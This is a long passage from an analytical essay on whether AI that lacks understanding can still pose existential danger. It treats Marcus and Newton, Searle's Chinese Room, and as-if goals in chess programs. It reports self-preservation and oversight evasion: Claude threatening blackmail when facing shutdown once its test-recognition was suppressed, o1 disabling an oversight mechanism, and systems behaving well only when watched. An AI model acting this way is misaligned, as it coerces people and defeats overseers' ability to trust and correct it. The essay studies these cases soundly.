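Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten strongest of these word patterns at each position across a range of layers. With the heaviest suppression, the model's accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero, but it still wrote fluently, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, hardly changed. Mancoridis and colleagues, who drew questions for their automated test from the same exam, argue that passing exams written for people does not show that a model understands. This result supports their argument, because it shows that a model can do well on such an exam with its machinery for multi-step reasoning largely switched off. But it also shows that the model has such machinery, which a pure parrot would lack.

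So the studies conflict less than their titles suggest, and together they fit the mixed picture that Beckmann and Queloz described. LeCun's claim that language models lack planning should be narrowed. When Claude completed a couplet, it already represented the rhyme word "fight" at the start of the line, and when Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "light", the words leading up to the rhyme changed to fit. But this planning covered only a single line of verse, and a takeover would require more extensive planning.

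Anthropic invited comments on the study from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory of human consciousness that inspired it. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues call the finding a landmark but stress that the model has no body and no lasting memory of events. The same collection includes a partial replication by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind on a model that anyone can download. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, questions how new the finding is, since earlier work at Anthropic had already traced hidden reasoning steps and planned rhymes in an older Claude.

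One of Anthropic's experiments connects understanding with danger. In the test, Claude acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail, but as it read the emails, before it had written anything, the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared among its internal patterns. When the researchers suppressed those patterns and others like them, the model threatened blackmail some of the time. Anthropic concludes that the good behaviour may have come partly from the model's recognising a test. Recognising a staged situation that nobody has labelled as staged is a kind of functional understanding, and here it made the model look safer than it might be outside the test. Hinton had told the New Statesman that machines with any sense would not let people know how much smarter they were. The experiment does not show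 a model hiding its abilities on purpose, but a model that can tell when it is being tested has the first ability it would need to do so.

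## Casey Newton and Gary Marcus on whether a flawed AI can be dangerous

Hinton thought Marcus was wrong about what language models understand. The journalist Casey Newton, who runs the newsletter Platformer and co-hosts the podcast Hard Fork, objected instead to the comfort he thought people take from views like Marcus's, and the argument that followed came closer to the charge of inconsistency. In *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, which he published in Platformer on 5 December 2024, Newton divides critics of AI into two camps. Those outside the industry tend to believe that AI "is fake and sucks", while those who build or study the systems tend to believe that it is "real and dangerous". Newton agrees with the second camp.

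Newton attributes four claims to the "fake and sucks" camp: language models cannot lead to superintelligence, because they only predict and do not understand concepts as people do; making them bigger has begun to bring diminishing returns; these limits are permanent, and companies may never find a way round them; and Silicon Valley will therefore probably never earn back its investment. He adds a conclusion that he says people rarely state, that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive "any time soon, if ever" and that language models will soon fade like NFTs, digital collectibles that were briefly a craze among investors. He writes that he has "come to associate" this view with Gary Marcus.

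Newton partly takes this back a few lines later. He writes that "Marcus doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", but that Marcus's arguments lend academic credentials to people who do. Newton ends by saying that both crowds "agree that AI could go really, really badly", which is odd after an essay about the comfort one of them takes.

The dangers Newton describes come mostly from AI's growing abilities. Amazon's chief security officer said that attempted attacks on the company rose from about 100 million a day to 750 million in six or seven months, and Newton presents this as a harm that generative AI is already doing. He also cites OpenAI's tests of its model o1, which tried to disable an oversight mechanism 5% of the time when researchers led it to expect a shutdown, though he adds that this is probably no reason to panic. Neither example comes close to human extinction, although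 "Does AI pose an existential threat?" is the first question he lists from the conference that prompted his essay.

### Marcus's reply

Marcus answered the next day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He accused Newton of a "false dichotomy" and of the common mistake of assuming that a stupid or overrated AI must be safe. He wrote that people can use a stupid AI that is "blind to facts" to make propaganda or deepfakes, and that an army could pick its targets with an AI that makes things up.

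The flaw has a different role in each of these examples. A propagandist doesn't care whether his statements are true, so he can use a machine that can't tell truth from falsehood. This is misuse, and the flaw doesn't prevent it. An army does care whether it is shooting at the right building, so the second example is a small delegation accident in which the flaw itself causes the harm.

Marcus also says that AI is real and that he uses speech recognition and web search almost every day. He considers language models "wildly overrated" but already dangerous, citing covert racism, deepfakes, propaganda, and discrimination in jobs, insurance and housing. He believes artificial general intelligence (AGI) "will come, just not soon", and that it will need hybrid systems that use language models as one tool among many.

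Marcus agreed with Newton on one important point, that society should prepare now for much more dangerous AI. He would bet a lot on diminishing returns but "wouldn't bet the entire species on it", and he thinks even a 5% chance that he is wrong would justify acting immediately. He can therefore consistently believe that language models are a dead end and still worry about what happens if he is wrong. This reasoning doesn't depend on how a stupid machine could do great harm.

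That 5% has turned out to matter. In the emails that Newton quotes, Marcus said generative AI "may or may not" improve, and that if it did, the cause would probably be something other than more data and computing power. Less than two years later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described "breathtaking leaps" in AI's autonomy and its skill at hacking. Marcus may still be right about the cause, but it would have been a mistake to plan for several years of slow progress.

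### Who misreported whom

Newton got much of Marcus's view right. Marcus doubts that bigger language models will become AGI, thinks returns are diminishing, and expects much of the money to be wasted. But "if ever" is wrong. Marcus had told Newton by email, on the day of the essay, that "we will get to AGI", and Newton reports later in the same essay that Marcus "believes that powerful AI will arrive", just not from generative AI.

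The comparison with NFTs is also wrong, though Newton had some excuse for it. He quotes Marcus as saying that AI "will soon flame out" and, a year earlier, that the generative AI field might come to a fairly swift end "at least at current valuations". That is a prediction about prices, and a language model can still do harm after its investors have lost their money.

The label "fake" is harder to judge. Newton says that by "AI" he means generative AI, and by "real" he means that it is a genuine innovation that will probably sustain a large and profitable industry. Marcus replies that of course AI is real and mentions satellite navigation, but that isn't generative AI, so his reply doesn't address Newton's claim. Marcus's doubts about the business put him fairly close to the "fake" camp as Newton defines it. But AI that is fake in this sense isn't necessarily safe, because an unprofitable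 product can hurt people for as long as they use it.

Marcus attributes to Newton an inference that Newton never states, that a stupid AI must be harmless. The comfort Newton calls phony is the belief that AI will soon vanish from sight, "possibly forever". If AI were about to disappear, so would most of its danger, whether it was clever or stupid. Newton thinks AI will stay and that people who expect the bubble to burst will be unprepared, so he is charging them with complacency rather than inconsistency.

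Newton also knew that crude tools do harm. He defended his essay in a follow-up for subscribers, Platformer's *What I learned from the "AI is fake and sucks" debate*. According to the technology critic Paris Marx in Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences*, Newton pointed there to his own reporting on deepfakes. Marcus understandably misread him, because a slogan that contrasts "fake and sucks" with "real and dangerous" looks like a choice, and anyone who picks "fake and sucks" seems to deny the danger. Marx replied to the slogan that AI "can both suck and be dangerous".

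Marcus also considered another reading of "phony comforts", on which unnamed people dismiss the risks because of criticisms like his. He called this silly, since sceptics tend to document risks and to criticise people such as LeCun who play them down. But LeCun does take comfort from the models' limitations. So on this reading, at least one prominent person takes the phony comfort Newton described, but Newton wrongly attributed it to Marcus.

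### How a flaw becomes a danger

David Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, explains more clearly than Newton or Marcus how a technology can be dangerous because it works badly. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, he distinguishes two ways a new technology can fail. It may work as intended but on a scale that brings unexpected results, which is roughly what Newton fears, or people may build it into important institutions before anyone has fixed its faults. Karpf thinks generative AI is dangerous "specifically because it does not work as-advertised".

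Karpf's example of the second failure is ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that is supposed to tell police where someone has fired a gun. He says the real trouble was that its error rate was always too high, although the worry in 2012 was that it might work too well and let the police listen in on the public. Police departments spent millions on it, and officers went out to look for gunfire that never happened and harassed the people they found there. It did harm because cities believed the sales pitch. If it had failed in a laboratory, only the company and its investors would have suffered.

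Marcus had made the same kind of argument about AI in an interview with Calcalist (2023). He described AutoGPT, a system in which one bot gets another to write computer code, "even though it doesn't understand things like security". The code would be full of security holes, and he called the whole thing "a disaster waiting to happen". In this argument, the bot is dangerous because it lacks understanding, so Marcus does not contradict himself by saying that AI is both flawed and dangerous.

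But a security hole or a wasted police patrol is not an existential threat. A flaw of this kind would become one only if people gave a flawed system control over something that could kill nearly everyone or wreck civilisation beyond repair. It isn't obvious that Marcus expects people to do that.

### Does Marcus hold the second claim?

Marcus has denied for years that the models understand. He said in Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021) that current systems "don't really have a sense of what makes sense". His view of extinction risk is more complicated and has changed.

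In June 2023 Marcus told the news agency AFP that criminals might use AI to cause mayhem in the markets, that America might wrongly blame Russia, and that the dispute could escalate into nuclear war. Briefly's version of the story, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, quotes him as adding, "Extinction? I don't know." He explained his view more fully that summer in *p(doom)*, named after the slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI kills everyone. He was "not all that worried" about extinction any time soon, because people are resourceful and live all over the planet, Covid had killed about one person in a thousand, and he doubted that even a nuclear war would reach every part of the earth. But he saw no good argument that the probability was zero, or even infinitesimal, and he pointed out that being unable to imagine something is poor evidence that it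 won't happen.

In the same post, Marcus proposed a second number, p(catastrophe), the chance of an incident that kills one percent or more of the population. He thought this was much higher than the first. One percent is now about 80 million people, so such an incident would be one of the worst events in history, but it would fall far short of an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. He worried most about what he called "mediocre AI", such as a language model in charge of military strategy, and stressed that the risk from AI is not the same as the risk from superintelligence.

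In May 2025, on the Doom Debates podcast episode *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*, Marcus still thought catastrophe likely but extinction, as he later put it, "vanishingly unlikely". Two months later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he raised his estimate for extinction to "maybe 3%". He was frightened that Elon Musk's company xAI couldn't stop its chatbot Grok from praising Hitler, while Musk talked of building tens of billions of robots and said that if AI turned out badly he would at least like to be alive to see it. Marcus imagined a reckless person with worldwide influence spreading an AI that he can't control and that is "massively empowered (not necessarily very smart)".

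This is the closest Marcus comes to making both claims about similar machines, and they are consistent because the disaster he fears doesn't require the ability he says the models lack. He says in the same post that Grok is "hardly smart enough to map out an effective world domination", but in his scenario Musk or someone like him recklessly supplies the robots, and the AI only has to go wrong.

Marcus's scenario also fails to explain how badly behaved robots would get from killing a great many people to killing everyone, the step he had always found implausible. He puts the chance that Musk gets his billion robots this decade near zero, and not much higher for the next. By the end of the post, he is warning of an AI that causes "significant harm to the world", a phrase from Sam Altman's Senate testimony that is broad enough to cover a bad recession. His estimate rose sharply within a month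 because of a week's news about one company, so it probably reflects his alarm more than the likelihood of extinction.

Marcus has since gone back to stressing the gap between danger and extinction. In December 2025, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, he said that nobody can really align language models, or make them reliably do what people want, and that they lack models of the world. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A colleague, Evan Hubinger, agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Marcus published two responses on consecutive days. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), he wrote that the leading companies were, by their own admission, doing something "irreversible and incredibly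 dangerous". In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026), he told a worried television presenter not to lose sleep over Coxon's scenario.

The two posts, made within 24 hours of each other, don't contradict each other, because something can be incredibly dangerous without killing every human being within four years. The second post is also consistent with the 3%, which came without a deadline. Marcus expects superintelligence eventually, but he objects that nobody has explained how a superintelligent machine, even one that wanted to take over, would manage "the complete annihilation of the human species". This is a good objection, but it also applies to his own story about the robots.

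So Marcus does hold the second claim, if it means only that AI could cause human extinction. He doesn't think extinction is likely, or that today's language models are about to cause it. He mostly warns about harm that is already happening, or a disaster that would leave most people alive.

### How "dangerous" turns into "existential"

Writers in the Newton dispute often shift from one of these claims to the other. Newton goes from a conference about existential threats to an AI that "could go really, really badly", which could mean anything from more hacking to the death of everyone. Mind Matters, a website that covered the quarrel, summarised him as insisting that AI *superintelligence* is real and dangerous, and coming soon. He had written only that AI is real and dangerous, and that nobody knows whether the models now in development will reach superintelligence. Marcus does this too,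 in a post where he defines a catastrophe as the death of at least one percent of humanity and later writes that "you can have catastrophe without mass death".

The same thing happened on a larger scale in September 2026. Reporting on the alarm Coxon had caused, Axios put Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction beside one from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", the same phrase Newton had used. He may have been estimating the chance of something much milder than extinction, though his figure looks like a higher estimate of the same thing.

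The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) describes a study of 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, and other experts. They put the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of the population by the end of the century at 2.1%, about five and a half times the 0.38% chance they gave to extinction. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, one of the sceptics whom Marcus accused Newton of ignoring, suspects that these forecasters are closer to the truth than a more pessimistic group, but she also thinks the wide spread of predictions shows how clueless everyone is.

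Some writers do claim both that AI is stupid and that the stakes are enormous. The Random Lengths News opinion piece *The Danger Isn't That AI Is Too Smart—It's That It's Stupid* (2026) argues that AI "is not intelligent at all" and that its decisions in critical fields "threaten catastrophic outcomes". One of its examples is a con man who claimed to play for the San Francisco 49ers. He had spread the claim all over the internet, so an AI search engine confirmed it when his victims checked. This fraud was serious, but far from catastrophic. Andrew Brown goes further in *Screaming in a windowless van*, where he calls AI "a threat to civilisation", though not because it will be a superhuman intelligence. He holds both claims at full strength if he means a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, but not if he means that public life will get much worse.

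Before accusing any of these people of inconsistency, a critic has to find out how large a harm they mean. Hardly anyone believes that a machine needs understanding to confirm a liar's story, so the premise that doing harm requires ability doesn't support the charge against the weaker claims. That premise becomes plausible only when the harm is so large that causing it would take skill.

### Contradictions that belong to nobody

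Another problem is that Newton's "fake and sucks" camp may not have many members. Benjamin Riley, a writer on education and a self-described AI sceptic, pressed him to name sceptics of this kind besides Marcus. Newton named only the journalist Ed Zitron and a blog called Pivot to AI. Riley then listed sceptics himself in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024). The programmer Simon Willison (2024), who is on the list, counted at least nine groups in it.

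One group, cognitive scientists such as Melanie Mitchell, thinks language models are poor at reasoning and abstraction, though many of them expect AI to improve by other means. Another, researchers on language and the brain, holds that producing fluent sentences doesn't show that a model understands them. Other groups worry about art and literature, or about schools. A "neo-Luddite" wing, which includes Zitron, thinks the business is rotten and may soon fail as NFTs did. The "Princeton School" of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor thinks AI is useful and sometimes harmful, but "not so powerful that it's going to kill us all". Another group explains the technology and enjoys finding its faults, and another centers on the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Marcus has his own category because he fits into several, and Riley says he could easily belong with the people who play down the risk of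 extinction.

Riley, a friend of Marcus's, says that the list is personal and incomplete. Even so, it shows that Newton's composite sceptic combines the scientists' view that models don't understand concepts with the view, held mainly by the neo-Luddites, that the industry is about to collapse. Many of the scientists would reject "if ever", as Marcus did.

A composite of this kind can be inconsistent even if every person in it is consistent. Suppose three people vote on the two claims and on a linking premise.

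| | AI does not understand | Nothing without understanding can be an existential threat | AI is an existential threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second person | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third person | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each of the three has a coherent view. The first reasons somewhat like LeCun and the third like Hinton. The second holds both claims that critics complain about, but avoids contradiction by rejecting the premise. Yet two of the three accept each statement, and the three statements cannot all be true. Someone who reads a lot of commentary on AI and remembers what "people" say will remember the majority positions in the bottom row, and may well conclude that people are confused.

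None of Riley's nine groups generally believes that AI will cause human extinction. To describe a sceptic who believes both that AI understands nothing and that it will kill us all, a critic would usually have to take the first belief from one of these groups and the second from Newton's other camp, whose members mostly think that AI is very capable.

Critics could most easily attribute both claims to Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, who are famous for denying that AI understands and for warning that it is dangerous. In a 2021 paper with two colleagues, they called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that stitch words together by probability without reference to meaning. Riley places them and the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane in what he calls the DAIR wing, after the research institute that Gebru founded. He says they see AI as powerful and dangerous, the latest in a long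 line of technologies that people have used for oppression.

But they don't make the second claim. When an open letter in March 2023 called for a pause in AI development and warned of minds that might replace humanity, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors on the parrots paper replied that it ignored the harm companies were already doing with these systems. Bender argued something similar after Coxon's resignation. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes her complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", in which the press listens to people from the industry and labels its critics sceptics. Marcus, who is more willing to discuss extinction, wrote in *p(doom)* that Gebru and Birhane are very likely right that the immediate effects will fall hardest on the dispossessed. He imagined rich families hiring human tutors while poor ones make do with a cheap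 chatbot that invents things.

On their account, a system can be both a parrot and powerful, because the power belongs largely to whoever deploys it. If an insurer uses a bad model to turn down claims, customers lose money whether or not the model understands what a claim is. If the model understood claims a little better, some of those customers might be paid.

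## John Searle's argument that a machine without a mind cannot threaten us

Bender and Gebru think a language model's power belongs largely to whoever deploys it. The philosopher John Searle went further and argued that a computer with no such person behind it can't threaten anyone, because it has no mind and so wants nothing. His defence of this claim, the motive premise, is the best known, and it rests on a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese without knowing the language. Searle taught at Berkeley and died in September 2025 (Quillette, *Do Androids Dream?*, 2025).

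### The Chinese Room

In his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle separates two views of AI. On the "weak" view, a computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind. On the "strong" view, a computer with the right program literally understands things, and so is a mind. He devised the Chinese Room to refute the strong view.

Searle imagines that he is alone in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols, which are only shapes to him. A rule book in English tells him which symbols to hand back when he receives certain others. People outside who read Chinese pass in symbols and regard them as questions and what he hands back as answers. When Searle retold the story in Scientific American in 1990, he compared the rule book to a computer program, the people who wrote it to the programmers, the baskets of symbols to a database, and himself to the computer.

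Suppose the rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. Someone asks what his favourite colour is, and he hands back a sensible reply without knowing that the question was about colours, or even that it was a question. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs the program, yet he doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running the program wouldn't understand it either, because rules for handling symbols by their shape (syntax) do not supply what the symbols mean (semantics).

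The most common objection is that the man is only part of a larger system, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head, and still not understand a word. Philosophers have argued about this for more than forty years.

The question of danger doesn't depend on who is right about understanding, because the Chinese Room story grants from the start that the answers are perfect. With a good enough rule book, someone outside the room could ask how to black out a city and get an answer that works. The argument therefore denies that a computer has conscious understanding but puts no limit on its capability. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, points out that Searle himself admitted this, accepting that a program running on a silicon chip might in principle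 reproduce all the outward behaviour of a human brain.

### The review of *Superintelligence*

In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger from machines far more intelligent than people. Searle reviewed it that October in *The New York Review of Books*, under the title "What Your Computer Can't Know".

His argument starts from a distinction between two kinds of fact. As The Hedgehog Review (2014) explains in a commentary by Ned O'Gorman, Searle thinks mountains and molecules exist whatever anyone believes, while money and marriage exist only because people have certain attitudes. He puts computation by machines in the same group as money. In a passage that the blog post New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017) reproduces, he says that when he adds 2 and 2 himself, the adding is real. When his pocket calculator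 does the sum, only a series of electrical changes really happens, and people interpret the changes as addition. The rest of the argument goes roughly like this:

1. What happens in a machine is computation only relative to a conscious observer who interprets it that way.
2. So nothing psychological really goes on in a computer, and it has no beliefs or desires.
3. A motive requires beliefs and desires, so a computer has no motives.
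4. Something without motives will not set out to destroy us.
5. So superintelligent computers that rise up and kill us "all by themselves" are not a real danger.

The philosopher Paul Schweizer examines the first step of Searle's argument at length in *Multiple Realization and the Computational Mind* and agrees that computation is not an intrinsic property of physical systems.

The second step doesn't follow from the first. An outsider could also interpret the changes in a brain as computation, and brains have minds. So the need for an interpreter shows at most that computing is not what gives a thing a mind, and a computer might still have one for some other reason. To rule that out, Searle turns to biology. Engineers used computer models to design artificial hearts, he says, but a model of a heart doesn't pump blood. An artificial heart has to duplicate what a real heart does. Likewise,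 an artificial brain would have to duplicate whatever in the brain produces consciousness, and a computer simulation doesn't.

Searle's reassurance covers computers as we know them, but not every machine that people might make. He allows that engineers might one day build an artificial brain out of a material quite different from brain tissue, just as they have built artificial hearts. Such a machine would be conscious, so it could have real motives, including malicious ones.

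Searle also anticipated the objection that it doesn't matter whether a computer is conscious if it behaves in the right way. He replied that behaviour is enough for many purposes. If a computer can fly an aeroplane, drive a car or win at chess, nobody need care that it is unconscious. But people who fear a maliciously motivated superintelligence are afraid of its malice, so he argued that the malice has to be real, and "without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real".

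Searle did find one danger easy to imagine, which was robots "programmed by a conscious mind to kill every recognizable human in sight". In a sympathetic summary, *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Peter Levine compares this with the misuse of other tools, from fires to nuclear reactions. But robots that killed every human in sight would have to find people who hid and overcome people who fought back. Searle evidently doesn't doubt that machines without understanding could do this, so he doesn't hold the ability premise. He comes close to making both of the claims that critics call inconsistent. He says that computers understand nothing and that somebody could use them to exterminate us, though he doesn't say this is likely.

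### A chess program that takes the queen

The IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In his review, Searle argues that it didn't literally play chess, because it wasn't conscious of its pieces, its opponent or anything else.

Suppose the program scores a position by adding up the pieces it has captured and subtracting those it has lost, at the values that beginners learn: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook, 9 for a queen. For each move *m* it looks at every possible reply *r*, and for each reply at every follow-up *f* of its own. It assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for it, so the value of a move is

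V(m) = min over r of [ max over f of score(m, r, f) ]

and it plays the move with the highest value. In one position it can win a pawn safely, which is worth 1. Alternatively, its rook can capture a bishop and give check. The opponent's only legal reply is to capture the rook, and then the program's knight can capture the queen. That line is worth 3 − 5 + 9 = 7, so the program gives up its rook.

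When a chess program sacrifices a rook to win its opponent's queen, anyone watching would say that it wanted the queen. Searle would answer that it wanted nothing, and that people merely describe it *as if* it did. Even if he is right, the opponent still loses the queen. An outcome that a machine steers towards without consciously wanting it can be called an *as-if goal*. Winning this particular queen is an as-if goal that no programmer specified. The programmers supplied a way of scoring positions, and the program found the sacrifice by searching.

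Häggström makes this point with stronger chess programs, which adjust their own scoring by playing many fast games against themselves. Such a program might come to score positions highly when both rooks are on the same file and the pawns stand in a certain way. It would then tend to put its rooks there, although nobody told it to. He calls this a "z-desire" (z for "zombie") and finds that calling it a z-desire rather than a desire makes no difference to how the program plays.

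Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, had used a chess computer to explain why people talk about machines in this way. He distinguished three ways to predict its next move. The *physical stance* works from the electrical state of the parts, which would take far too long. The *design stance* works through the program's instructions one at a time, but even in 1971 the best chess programs were too complicated for their own designers to do this. The *intentional stance* treats the computer as a rational player, so you assume it has certain goals and information and work out the best move for a player in that position. A person who asks "what would I do if I wanted that queen?" might see a rook sacrifice coming. Dennett says that people are free to refuse to reason this way because the machine has no real wants, but they would probably lose the game.

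Dennett says here that people can call the computer's desires "desires" or "Intentional whatnots" and will make the same predictions either way. He doesn't claim that the computer really has desires. He holds that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to somebody who is trying to predict it, which sounds a lot like Searle's first premise. On this account, a machine has a goal if someone can predict its behavior by assuming that it has the goal. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* observes that researchers already talk about language models this way. So a person can agree with Searle that a machine's goals depend on an interpreter and still expect the machine to defeat them.

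One might object that goals cannot have any effect if they depend on an interpreter, because an observer with enough ingenuity can interpret almost any object as running almost any program. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, Mark Bishop uses this freedom of interpretation to argue against machine consciousness. A robot whose program supposedly makes it conscious passes through a series of states in one run. A rock also passes through a series of states as it warms and cools. If an observer pairs the robot's states with the rock's, the rock counts as having gone through the same run. If the run were enough for consciousness, the rock would be conscious, and so would a chair. Bishop thinks this absurd, so he rejects machine consciousness.

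He may or may not be right about consciousness, but the rock and the program are very different for someone playing against the machine. The pairing between them fits only one run, and only after it has happened. If you had moved your queen to safety, the program would have found another way to win material, while the rock would have warmed and cooled as before. The program's moves depend on yours in a way that keeps winning your pieces, whether or not anybody interprets them.

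Admittedly, a capture in chess, like money, exists only because people accept certain rules, so a follower of Searle might say that without people the computer hasn't won anything. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, which Rob Bensinger wrote in January 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has an example that avoids this problem. You are standing on a giant chessboard, and Deep Blue is steering a robotic knight that can crush you. The knight can kill you whether or not Deep Blue meets somebody's definition of a chess player, because your death doesn't depend on anyone accepting rules.

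### Whether "no malice" means "no harm"

Searle draws two conclusions that sound alike. The first is that computers will not *intentionally* set out to destroy us because of their own beliefs and desires, which is true almost by definition if they have none. The second is that we are in no real danger of being killed by computers acting by themselves. To get from the first to the second, he needs to assume that a computer could kill us by itself only if it meant to.

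Searle seems to assume that every deadly machine must have a real motive behind it, either its own or a person's. That leaves out machines that do what nobody wanted. MIRI gives the example of the trading firm Knight Capital, whose defective software made millions of automated trades in forty-five minutes in 2012 and lost the firm $440 million. The programmers didn't intend this, and the software had no intentions. Losing $440 million is a long way from human extinction, but Searle's robots could go wrong in the same way. Their programmer might want to kill only enemy soldiers but mistakenly write a rule for recognising soldiers that matches every human being. The robots would then run the same code as ones built to kill everybody, so if Searle finds it easy to imagine those, he should find this accident easy to imagine too.

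A machine could also kill people without any such blunder in the code. Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, says the worry is machines that make high-quality decisions in pursuit of an objective that people have specified imperfectly. When the objective depends on only some of the variables in a decision, the machine will often push the others to extremes if that gains it anything. A system that runs a dam to sell as much electricity as possible, with no term in its objective for the farms downstream, will leave them dry or flood them for one more unit of power, even though nobody wishes the farmers harm. Russell adds that a sufficiently capable system will also try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because it needs both to finish its task.

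MIRI compares such a system to an invasive species, which can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them. Some invasive species are plants, which most people think have neither malice nor minds. The comparison shows that extinction doesn't require malice, but not that a machine could cause ours. A weed spreads by reproducing and doesn't have to outwit people who can switch it off, as a machine would.

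In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, Bill Hibbard (2014) quotes Searle's remark that inner mental processes matter and external behaviour does not. Hibbard thinks this is backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. The criticism is slightly unfair, because Searle was discussing how to build an artificial brain, and a builder who wanted consciousness would have to get the inner processes right. But Hibbard's examples are good. He imagines computers that run the whole world economy and keep every human being company. A system whose objective is to win people's approval might achieve this more easily by changing people than by pleasing them, and it could change all of us without intending any harm.

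The philosopher David Chalmers set Searle's objection aside in *The Singularity* (2010), four years before the review. He thinks Searle is wrong about computers, and that a copy of a brain's internal computational structure would have a mind. But he didn't want his argument about superintelligence to depend on this, so he stipulated that "intelligence" would mean only behaviour and dispositions to behave. He wrote that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not they are truly conscious. The transformed world might be a better one. The claim is also conditional, since Chalmers doesn't show here that anything unconscious could produce such outputs, and someone who accepts the ability premise could deny that unconscious systems ever will.

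Searle concedes that a computer copy of a person's brain could in principle do whatever that person would do, which makes it hard for him to argue that a machine without a mind cannot threaten us. Häggström imagines a computer that reproduces a particular woman's brain in every detail that affects her behaviour. Suppose she comes to want to wipe out humanity. On Searle's view, her copy wants nothing. But if she would spend ten years patiently acquiring a weapon and hiding her intentions from her friends, the copy would do the same in the same circumstances. The copy is therefore as dangerous as she is, even though it only behaves as if it had her motive.

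The motive premise therefore fails this test. Searle may be right that computers have no conscious desires, but the woman's copy is deadly without them. Its as-if goals make it deadly, and even a simple chess program has goals of that kind.

Malicious behaviour can be dangerous even without real malice behind it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude's internal signs that a test was fake, the model sometimes threatened an executive with blackmail. If Searle is right, it felt no fear of being shut down and no ill will towards the man, but a real executive would still have received the threat. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly notes that a system able to tell when it is being watched could behave well under supervision and badly the rest of the time, even if it were completely unconscious.

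Part of Searle's case still holds despite these objections. If he is right, an AI that killed us would deserve no blame, and nobody would wrong it by switching it off. MIRI isn't convinced that AI must be unconscious, but agrees that we would have to take a conscious machine's welfare into account. It compares the question to whether bears are conscious, which affects how we ought to treat them but hardly affects what precautions a hiker should take.

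### What a defender of Searle could answer

Searle's narrow conclusion can reasonably be defended as a reply to the many people who believe something like the story that computers will become conscious, resent their makers and rebel. If he is right about consciousness, no ordinary computer will ever resent anyone. But the book he was reviewing, by Bostrom, describes a different danger. Bostrom wrote that his definition of superintelligence was "noncommittal regarding qualia", meaning conscious experiences, and added in a footnote that whether a machine could have true intentionality (thoughts that are really about something) seemed irrelevant to his concerns. MIRI notes that Searle mentions neither passage.

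Levine's defence is that our best computers are no more likely than our tables and chairs to rise up against us, because none of them wants anything. This is true if it is a claim about wanting. But a chess program, unlike a table, compares possible actions and carries out the one that scores best. Anyone who groups the two together because neither is conscious will miss this difference, which matters to the person playing against the program.

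Bishop has a more interesting answer. He thinks that any apparent goal in a robot is at best a reflection of its designer's wishes, and he asks on what basis a robot that can't form its own goals would set out to subjugate mankind. The self-taught rook manoeuvre doesn't completely answer him, because the program found a new means of winning at chess but never adopted a different goal. However, Russell's machine doesn't need a new ultimate goal either, because the harm comes from the means it finds to pursue the one its designers gave it.

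The defender could also drop the claim about motives and argue about abilities instead, saying that as-if goals can guide a machine in chess but not in the world, where the rules keep changing. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith take a similar position in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, arguing that nobody can model the human neurocognitive system well enough to build artificial general intelligence. William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that they show this to be impossible only in practice and only with present mathematics. Whoever is right, a defender who relies on this ability premise needs evidence about what machines can do. The Chinese Room can't provide any, because it assumes that the machine performs perfectly.

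Finally, consciousness might affect what an AI does, even if lacking it wouldn't make the AI harmless. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues that an AI with good reason to believe itself unconscious would be safer. It might see no reason why being shut down should matter. An AI that thought itself conscious might decide that its own happiness outweighed ours, and that morality required it to replace us. The paper still expects problems of alignment and misuse with unconscious AI, so it claims much less than Searle did.

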